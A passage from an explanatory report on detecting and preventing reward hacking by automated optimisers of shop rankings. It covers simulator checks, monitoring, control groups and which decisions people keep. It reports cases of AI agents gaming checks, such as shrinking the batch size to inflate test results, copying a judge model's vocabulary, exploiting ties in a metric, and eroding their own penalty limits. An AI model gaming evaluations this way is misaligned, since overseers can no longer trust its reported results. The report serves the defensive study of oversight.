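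Shi and colleagues left prices out of the simulator and gave the learner a reward of 1 for each purchase. Even a strong optimiser exploiting that score could not reveal that litter loses money. Similarly, if simulated customers never return, the test cannot show whether a product sold at a loss is a loss leader or simply loses money.

Simulators can also become outdated. In another test, the same researchers trained a search engine on one day's simulated customers and evaluated it on simulations of later customers. When they built the simulator by copying past behaviour, the search engine did worse than a random policy after a month. Their method, which learned the behaviour of customers and search engine together, performed better.

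Simulators that use language models have similar problems. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tested the same GPT-5.5 agent and changed only the simulated user. The agent's average reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796, and in retail tasks the gap between simulated users reached 0.298. A difference that large could hide most effects a shop would want to measure.

The reward also did not indicate how realistic the simulated users were. In telecoms tasks, the agent earned the same reward of 0.947 with two simulated users whose quality scores were 0.474 and 0.737. A shop therefore cannot validate a simulator by checking that the total score it produces looks plausible.

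Evidence from Shopify is more favourable. *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model shoppers goals and habits based on each shop's traffic and let them browse two versions of the site. The simulation predicted the direction of the real change in how often people added products to their carts 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. However, these tests changed the appearance of the shop and did not involve an optimiser searching for the simulator's mistakes, so simulated results for an optimised ranking could be less reliable.

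The best way to check a simulator is to repeat past experiments in it. In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with data from a large Asian shopping platform, comparing the same two recommendation policies in simulation and in a real A/B test. The simulator they trained on complete shopping sessions came closest to the real effect. They point out that predicting a customer's next action does not show that a simulator reproduces long-term behaviour.

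The past experiments used to test for reward hacking should include some that went badly. When Song and colleagues made search results worse, searches rose at once and visits fell only later. A useful simulator would reproduce this pattern. If the simulated customers leave immediately, an optimiser will never learn to raise activity temporarily by showing poor results.

A shop can also run the attack in several simulators with different assumptions about customers' patience, price sensitivity and return visits. If an exploit works in all of them, the shop should fix it. If it works in only one, the shop should find out which assumption makes it work and check that assumption against customer records. Bai, Guan and Wang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation*, automated a related check by training a model to rate the quality of simulated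 customer data and using the ratings to scale the rewards from that data.

### What a stronger optimiser may find

A failed attack sets only a rough limit on how common an exploit can be. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of finding an exploit, 300 attempts will miss it about 5 per cent of the time, rising to 74 per cent if the chance is 0.1 per cent. Even at the lower chance, an optimiser that makes 10,000 attempts on the live site will almost certainly find it.

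| Attempts | Chance of finding a 1% exploit | Chance of finding a 0.1% exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the same point about systems that generate many candidates and keep the highest-scoring one, since more candidates can expose rarer scoring errors. The test should therefore search at least as much as the live optimiser will. Even then, the calculation covers only attempts of the same kind. A language-model agent that can edit the boosting rules may find exploits that random changes to the weights never would.

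Small edits can be enough to exploit an objective. In a production case that Wahi describes, a program revised the instructions given to a language model, and a second model judged the first model's explanations. One revision copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the first model's precision at identifying defects did not change. An agent that rewrites product titles or boosting rules could exploit a relevance model in the same way, so the shop should measure the agent's results with something other than that model.

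*SimHack* (2026) describes a small simulator that estimates, before training begins, how the shares of correct, hacking and other behaviour will change under a new training plan. The simulator learns from a few earlier training runs, so it would give little warning of an exploit that none of them contained.

Each fix also changes which exploits the optimiser will find next. If a shop removes the strategic bonus to close the litter exploit, the optimiser may instead promote high-priced products that make small losses. The shop therefore needs to repeat the full attack after each fix, as well as the test for the exploit it has just closed.

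## Monitoring live rankings and deciding what people must approve

Tests before launch cannot find every exploit, so a shop also has to watch the ranking while customers use it. The score is a poor way to detect reward hacking, because reward hacking raises it. The shop needs to measure each goal in the score separately. It also has to decide which changes an optimiser may make without a person's approval.

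### What to measure

The simplest safeguard is to log every term of the score separately. Suppose the $12 litter that loses $2 a bag grows from 20 to 40 per cent of sales, and the $11 cat food that earns $3 makes up the rest. With the default weights from *Relevance, Features, and Reward* and without the click term, the average sale changes as follows.

| | 20% litter | 40% litter |
|---|---|---|
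| Price × 1.0 | 11.2 | 11.4 |
| Margin × 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Strategic flag × 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Score per sale** | **12.4** | **12.6** |
| Margin per sale | $2 | $1 |

The score rises by 1.6 per cent and revenue by 1.8 per cent, while margin halves. Someone who saw only the score and revenue would call the change a success.

The shop should also split these figures by category. If litter and cat food made up 5 per cent of all orders, the margin on the shop's average order would fall by only 5 cents, and ordinary variation could easily hide that.

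Each form of gaming leaves a different pattern in the metrics.

| Form of gaming | What rises | What falls |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting loss-making products for a bonus | Revenue, share of strategic items | Margin per order |
| Replacing large packs with small ones | Number of strategic purchases | Revenue and quantity per strategic purchase |
| Filling the page with cheap items | Clicks, sometimes orders | Median price displayed, revenue per search |
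| Promoting flashy or misleading items | Clicks | Purchases per click |
| Promoting products that customers send back | Sales at first, returns later | Margin after refunds |
| Keeping people searching with poor results | Clicks and searches per visit | Long visits to product pages, later repeat visits |

No single metric covers all six. Purchases per click would miss the page of $2 items in the earlier example, because 0.5 per cent of clicks led to a purchase both before and after the change. The number of orders doubled, and only the prices and revenue revealed the problem.

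A change in one of these metrics is a reason to look at the pages, but it doesn't prove gaming, because margin per order also falls when a supplier raises its prices, and the median price falls during a sale. Comparing customers who see the optimised ranking with customers who see a trusted one over the same days rules out most of these other explanations.

Sales figures also vary a lot by chance. In *Don't measure search with end of funnel conversions*, the blogger softwaredoug (2026) recalls that Shopify judged search experiments by gross merchandise value (GMV), and warns that one customer buying a $50,000 watch can ruin such a test. In a group with 10,000 orders averaging $20, that watch would raise revenue by 25 per cent. He recommends measuring clicks, time spent on results and how often shoppers add items to the cart, because these actions happen more often and relate more directly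 to search.

Those signals can raise an alarm within days, but the click examples show why they make a poor goal. A shop could use them to stop a bad test early and still require evidence on margin before launching anything. It could also cap the value of any one order in its revenue and margin figures, so that a single watch cannot decide the result.

The shop should also log the weights that the live site uses. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes an agent that compared each item's live score with the underlying click prediction to work out the weight in effect. For one item, that weight was 67 times lower than the value the operator had set, because an unrelated traffic-limiting system had changed it. A test using the intended weights would have evaluated a ranking that customers never saw.

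### Keeping a control group for months

Repeat visits are the hardest of these metrics to measure because people need time to change their habits. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects evidence from technology companies, estimates that changes to social media rankings take about a month to reach half of their final effect on daily use. If the effect grows smoothly towards its final size, a one-week test would detect about 15 per cent of it, a two-week test 28 per cent and a three-month test 88 per cent.

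Short tests can even get the direction of an effect wrong. YouTube once demoted videos that it considered trashy or similar to tabloid journalism. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5 per cent less, but after three months they were watching more than a group without the change. When Facebook tried sending people only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more than the control group after a year. A company that evaluated either change after a few weeks would have rejected it. An optimiser that evaluates its own changes after a few hours will make this mistake systematically.

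A shop can avoid it by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of customers on the relevance ranking without boosts for at least several months. Comparing this group with other customers then shows the combined effect of every change the optimiser has made, including those too small to detect in their own tests. The shop should still update the relevance model for both groups, because otherwise the comparison would mix the optimiser's effect with that of an ageing model.

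The right duration depends on how often customers buy. *Evaluating for the long term* notes that ordinary experiments measure retention poorly on services where people decide every 30 days whether to renew. Customers buy litter at similar intervals, because someone who has just bought a large bag may have no reason to return for weeks.

### Why predicted gains mislead

Live tests take time and may expose customers to bad rankings, so optimisers often rely on estimates from past data. Sortify, an agent at the shopping platform Shopee, shows how much those estimates can differ from live results. Cheng and colleagues built it to retune the seven settings of a product-recommendation formula about every four hours. Each time, it collects three and a half hours of live data, tries 5,000 combinations of settings on past data, and puts the best one on the live site without anyone having to approve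 the change.

Sortify's main offline measure is how much predicted GMV influences the order of products. For each pair of products, it calculates how much each factor contributes to the difference between their scores. It then takes the absolute value of each contribution and divides it by the sum of those absolute values. Finally, it averages the resulting shares over many pairs, giving more weight to pairs near the top of the page.

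In the example of the litter and the cat food, price puts the litter ahead by 1.0, margin puts the cat food ahead by 2.0, and the strategic bonus puts the litter ahead by 2.0. Ignoring signs, the contributions total 5.0, so price has 20 per cent of the influence, and margin and the bonus have 40 per cent each. The litter still ranks above the cat food. A shop that tracked these shares would know which factors were deciding the order, but a large share for margin would not mean that profitable products came first.

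A rise in GMV's influence therefore does not mean that sales will rise. Cheng and colleagues report both the offline measure and the live results for two rounds in one market.

| Change from baseline | Round 2 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of GMV on the ranking (offline) | +18.2% | +41.6% |
| Live GMV | −3.6% | +9.2% |
| Live orders | 0.0% | +12.5% |
| Live advertising revenue | +0.7% | +5.7% |
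| Value to advertisers | +7.9% | −8.9% |

In round 2, the ranking depended more on predicted GMV, but actual GMV fell. Round 7 looks much better, but it ran early in the morning and covered only about 12,000 impressions, so chance could account for much of the gain. In rounds 3 to 6, live GMV changed by between −1.5 and +1.9 per cent.

The value that advertisers got for their money fell in every round after the second, but someone monitoring only the main goal would have seen a fairly steady improvement. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that pursuing GMV and orders can systematically reduce advertisers' value for money.

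Picking the best of many noisy results adds another error. In *EvoRank*, Patel and Patel (2026) tested a similar search loop on public shopping data, with relevance, purchases and revenue as competing goals. They warn that selection under noise favours lucky candidates, so a loop can seem to make steady progress while finding nothing that works on new data. Suppose 12 changes have no effect on sales, but noise gives each measurement a standard deviation of 3 per cent. The best of the 12 will appear to raise sales by about 4.9 per cent on average, and the best of 100 by about 7.5 per cent.

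The remedy is to test the winning settings again on new data. In Shopee's other market, GMV beat the control in only 30 per cent of the agent's first 11 rounds and fell by 2.4 per cent on average. Engineers narrowed the search and ran 12 more rounds, only one of which improved both GMV and advertising revenue. They froze the settings from that round and tested them for seven days. GMV per user rose by 4.15 per cent and advertising revenue by 3.58 per cent. This test is much stronger evidence than the best of 12 short rounds.

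The winning formula gave clicks far more weight than orders or GMV. Orders per user barely changed, and almost all the gain came from a higher value per order, so the formula did not fill the page with cheap items. This is evidence that a large click weight can sometimes work well for a shop. But the published results do not cover margin, returns or repeat visits, and seven days would have been too short to judge the last two.

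Offline estimates can still help decide what to test. *Offline Multi-Objective Optimization (OMOO) in Search Page Layout Optimization Using Off-policy Evaluation* (Lahiri, Qin and Liu, 2024) describes a model at Amazon that predicts how different weights would affect four metrics. The paper reports that the model picked the better of two ranking policies on three of the four. It predicted amounts less accurately, overestimating one metric by about 15 per cent. A shop could use such a model to discard bad weights before customers see them, and rely on live tests to measure the size of any gain.

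### How Sortify limits its own changes

People choose Sortify's goal and its limits, such as a maximum fall in the influence of predicted orders. The program then maximises

10 × (relative rise in GMV's influence) − Σ λv²,

where v is the amount by which a setting breaks a limit and λ is the penalty weight for that limit. With λ at 15,000, breaking a limit by 1 percentage point costs 1.5 points, as much as the program gains from a 15 per cent rise in GMV's influence. Breaking it by 10 points costs a hundred times more. The formula therefore tolerates small breaches and discourages large ones.

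The program adjusts the penalties after each round. It multiplies λ by e^0.25, an increase of 28 per cent, if the ranking broke a limit, and by e^−0.08, a decrease of 8 per cent, if the ranking kept within it. Cheng and colleagues made the increase larger than the decrease because they considered a breach worse than an overly strict limit.

The rule still allows regular breaches. About three compliant rounds offset the penalty increase from one breach, so the penalty stays roughly level when the ranking breaks the limit in 24 per cent of rounds. If breaches are rarer, the penalty shrinks until the program breaks the limit more often. This may be acceptable for a target such as the share of advertisements, but a shop that never wants to sell below cost needs a minimum margin that the program cannot breach for a higher score.

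A language model reviews the last 20 rounds and can then correct the estimated relationship between offline and live results by up to 0.1 in either direction, or multiply a penalty by anything from 0.5 to 2, or do both. The program rejects any proposal that doesn't cite particular past rounds as evidence. Code enforces these limits and also keeps every penalty between 1,000 and 80,000. If the model fails to answer, the program makes no adjustment. A permanent log records each change.

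Limiting the size of each change does not prevent repeated changes from adding up in one direction. If the language model halved a penalty of 15,000 in every round, and nothing else changed it, the penalty would reach the floor of 1,000 after four rounds, or 16 hours. Breaking a limit by 1 point would then cancel out the program's gain from a 1 per cent rise in GMV's influence, instead of a 15 per cent rise. A shop that gave an agent this power should also limit the total change per day or week.

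Engineers still make the slower decisions about which settings to freeze, whether to run a longer test and whether to give the settings to all customers. But each four-hour round affects real shoppers, so the settings may already have harmed some of them before engineers approve anything.

### How people supervise other agents

*RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of reward hacking by agents that improve a recommender at Google. The agents propose changes to a model, write the code, train the model and keep the changes that raise its test results. In one session, the agents raised the results by cutting the batch size from about 8,000 examples to 1,000, which did not make the model any better.

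The trick worked because the model learns by picking the right item from among the others in the same batch, and the agents had made this easier by shrinking the batch. A random guess is right about once in 8,000 attempts with a batch of 8,000, and eight times as often with a batch of 1,000. People noticed the change and reversed it.

The system normally also requires other metrics to stay above set thresholds. These give little protection if they share the same flaw, and any metric calculated from the smaller batches would also have improved. It is safer to keep the test where the agent cannot edit it and to use the same candidates for every version of the model. In a shop, an agent that edits boosting rules should not be able to change how the shop counts clicks, attributes sales or calculates margin.

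Pan and colleagues report that the same system also produced real improvements, with its best model raising user satisfaction by 3.77 per cent in a live test. They consider the agents' search for shortcuts useful in itself because it exposed weaknesses in how the company evaluated its models.

*Weight Coding* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful test at Pinterest, where an agent directly edits the numbers inside a trained model that finds images. The agent searches for edits using one day's data. It then remeasures the larger effects on other days and discards those that change sign, as 23 per cent did. Engineers choose what to test live using data from further days that the agent never used in its search, and metrics outside its goal.

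This process also exposed a loophole in the test, which counted how many images scored strictly higher than the one a person had chosen, so ties counted in the model's favour. An edit that made the model's descriptions of different images indistinguishable raised the main result from 0.626 to 0.639. The researchers removed the advantage by ranking tied images ahead of the chosen one.

On average, the gains were 4.5 percentage points smaller on the unused days than on the day of the search, but they remained positive. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might still have exploited patterns common to all the days. Over the whole project, the agent evaluated more than 2,000 edits and about 190,000 candidates from automated searches.

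In their live tests, the results depended heavily on the goal that people chose. The agent adjusted the same 2,128 numbers for two goals. One was to increase all kinds of engagement, and the other was to increase saves while limiting clicks and products. The table compares one edited model for each goal.

| Change per user, or in share of images displayed | Goal: all engagement | Goal: saves |
|---|---|---|
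| Close-up views | +6.7% | +7.6% |
| Saves | −0.3% | +10.7% |
| Long clicks | +97.0% | −24.9% |
| Share of products | +147.9% | −37.8% |

These figures cover only images supplied by the edited model. Pinterest's final ranker favoured those images, which took views away from other sources, so the gains for the whole site would have been smaller. A shop faces the same problem if it measures only the products its optimiser boosts. It should measure the whole order, since a sale of a boosted product may replace a sale of another product.

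At YouTube, agents also rewrite the reward. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an offline agent that proposes changes and an online agent that chooses which to test on users. The offline agent analyses records of user behaviour, then edits the code that defines what the ranking model learns to predict. One edit multiplied the existing reward by a new factor for active engagement with the site. This edit raised the main company-wide metric by 0.05 per cent.

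A model's training error does not show whether a new reward is better, because some rewards are easier to predict than others. The agents therefore check each new reward against a separate measure, such as how well the model's predictions match long watches. That measure is also a proxy, so the final judgement depends on the live metrics and the engineers who review them at the end. The engineers also supply the initial research idea.

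The instructions to the online agent include limits, such as not letting one metric rise by more than 1 per cent. A language model may fail to follow an instruction, so a shop should not rely on a written limit alone.

*CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which an agent divides a fixed budget among the sources that supply candidate videos. The system enforces this budget, its main limit, in code. If the agent's proposal would exceed the budget, a numerical optimiser replaces it with the closest one that fits. The agent must also give a short reason for each change and rate its confidence as high, medium or low.

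The agent's reasons help a supervisor check its decisions. If the agent cuts a source because few people watch its videos, the supervisor can look up the viewing figures. But a change can fail even when the reason for it is plausible. In the second of three rounds, the agent shifted the budget too far and achieved no measurable improvement. After several more cycles, it found an allocation that raised viewing sessions by 0.16 per cent.

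CORAL applies its changes to the live system every three days while a person watches. Azhar and colleagues plan to replace this supervision gradually with automatic limits as they gain confidence in the agent.

Other companies require approval earlier. In *AutoLR* (2026), agents do everything from research to packaging a finished candidate, but engineers decide what enters a live test and what goes to all users. In *MLE Agents* (2026), a paper from Meta, engineers stay in charge of the goal, the direction of the search and the final review. At the video company Kuaishou, people choose the goal, the test metric and the kinds of edit an agent may make (Ling, Li and colleagues, *RecHarness*, 2026).

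| System | What people decide | Does a person approve each change before users see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sortify | Goal, limits, longer tests, full launch | No |
| CORAL | Goal and budget | No |
| YouTube's agents | Initial idea, final review of metrics | No |
| Weight coding | Goal, live tests, launch | Yes |
| *AutoLR* | Live tests, launch | Yes |

### Which decisions people should keep

The most important distinction is between the weights that define the goal and the settings the optimiser uses to pursue it. In Prytula's shop, the four weights define the goal, and the boosts are settings. An agent can change the boosts thousands of times without changing what counts as success. If it can also raise the strategic bonus, γ, it can increase the score without improving the ranking.

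The line between adjusting the means and changing the goal is not always clear. Sortify's seven settings are only a means to its goal, but its penalties determine how much GMV influence justifies breaking a limit, so the program changes part of the goal when it adjusts the penalties. YouTube's agents change the reward openly, and people can judge the result only because the final metrics stay fixed.

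A shop could divide the decisions as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Terms of the score and their weights | People, with estimates and proposals from agents |
| Limits on margin, relevance and approved losses | People, with code that enforces them |
| Test data and the calculation of each metric | People, with no editing access for the agent |
| Boosts and other settings within the limits | Agent |
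| Small live tests of pre-approved kinds of change | Agent |
| New kinds of change, and launch to all customers | People |
| Return to the trusted ranking | Automatic alarm or any person on duty |
| Restart after an alarm | People |

People should choose the terms and weights because these are judgements about what the business wants. Data can help estimate how much later margin a litter sale causes, but it can't determine whether the shop should accept lower profits this year to gain customers. The person who approves a weight should also know its value in money, because a manager who would reject a $5 bonus for every bag of litter might easily approve a γ of 2.0.

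Launching a bad ranking can harm every customer, whereas returning to a trusted ranking by mistake usually loses only a few days of a small gain, so it makes sense to require approval for a launch and let an alarm trigger a rollback. *RecSys Factory* combines approval and automatic rollback in a similar way. In one case, the operator adopted only three of the agent's recommendations, and an automatic rollback was available for the next 14 days but was not needed.

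People still have to set the threshold for returning to the trusted ranking. A shop might switch back if margin per order stays 10 per cent below the control group's for two days. It should also keep the old ranking working and practise the rollback in advance.

### Whether review can keep up

Human approval protects a shop only if people have time to review experiments carefully. Wang and colleagues estimate that their agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 when engineers run them by hand. If a careful review took two hours, reviewing 100 experiments would take 200 hours a week, the full-time work of five people.

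Few experiments reach launch, so people can review the ones that do more thoroughly. Wang and colleagues list nine improvements across two parts of YouTube, which is few enough to review easily. But almost all live tests still go without individual review, and users see those too, so limits in code and automatic alarms have to protect those users.

Reviewing only the winners also makes the reviewer's task harder. Suppose 2 of 100 experiments are hacks and the shop reviews the five with the highest scores. Because hacks raise the score, both may be among the five. Hacks would then make up 40 per cent of the experiments the reviewer sees, and both would have excellent results.

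Chance produces false winners as well. With the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one useless change in 40 will look like a real improvement. A team that tested five useless changes a week would get one false winner about every eight weeks, while agents that tested 100 would get two or three every week. Repeating each successful test on new customers would reduce the agents' false winners to about one every 16 weeks. Repeating tests does not help against reward hacking, because a page of $2 items will attract extra clicks in every test.

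Reviewers therefore need to look at more than the metrics. In the RecEvolve case, the results looked good, but the change was a smaller batch. A useful review would check whether the change affects the test, which term of the score produced the gain, and what the pages now look like. YouTube's agents make part of this review easier by submitting only the difference from the current configuration, with a short explanation.

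Too many tests can also use up the control group. If each test needed a separate 1 per cent of customers for a week, 100 tests in the same week would leave nobody for the control group. The shop has to reserve its long-running control group before it assigns customers to the agents.

The case for more automation is still strong. The average improvement from YouTube's agents was larger than that of 64 per cent of the manual launches from the previous six months on the company-wide metric, and 73 per cent on the metric for that part of the site. The agents found a good combination of four reward settings in two weeks, after engineers had tried and failed for several months. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months. A shop that insisted on manual tuning would give up such gains and leave poor settings in place for longer.

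Human review has also failed where no agents were involved. Bing's bug looked like a success on its executives' main metrics, Amazon kept pop-up ads because they won tests, and Facebook's managers left most of the feed's weights in place after they knew about the side effects. An automatic margin check isn't affected by fatigue and applies to every experiment, including those that run at night.

But an automatic check detects only what somebody thought to measure. In RecEvolve, people found the exploit that the metrics had rewarded. Automation is safest for checks, small reversible changes and rollbacks, where the shop knows what a bad result looks like. People's time is better spent reviewing new kinds of change, the highest-scoring results and a random sample of the rest. If reviewers cannot keep up with those, the shop should run fewer experiments.

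### Keeping a written record

A reviewer also needs to know what the shop was trying to achieve. Gilbert and colleagues propose recording this in a document called a Reward Report. Its six sections cover basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, the technical design, the evaluation and the plans for maintenance. The report is meant to be updated as the system changes, and each version refers back to earlier ones.

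The most useful parts for a ranking score are short. A pet shop's report might include these entries:

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Higher margin per customer over six months |
| Performance metrics | Sales, margin, strategic purchases and clicks, each listed separately |
| Oversight metrics | Returns, median price displayed, repeat visits compared with the control group |
| Failure modes | Promoting litter to people who never return; filling pages with $2 items |
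| Update triggers | A supplier raises the price of an approved loss leader; an alarm causes a rollback |
| Changelog | Litter bonus cut from $5 to $3 after a new estimate of return visits, with the date and the name of the person who approved it |

The changelog records who approved a loss and why, which helps investigators tell a planned loss leader from a hack. Without it, they may have to guess, particularly if whoever set the bonus has left.

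An agent that retunes a ranking six times a day makes about 2,200 changes a year, too many for people to describe by hand. A program can log the settings, the weights in use and the results, as Sortify does. People need to write entries only when they change the goal, a weight, a limit or a metric, or when they approve a launch. If they can't keep up with those entries, the goal is probably changing too fast for anyone to judge whether the optimiser is meeting it.

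Gilbert and colleagues offer three example reports but no evidence that companies that keep such records cause less harm. Facebook's managers kept weights whose effects they already knew, and a record would not have stopped them. It would, however, have shown more clearly what they knew, which alternatives their staff had proposed and who had rejected those alternatives.
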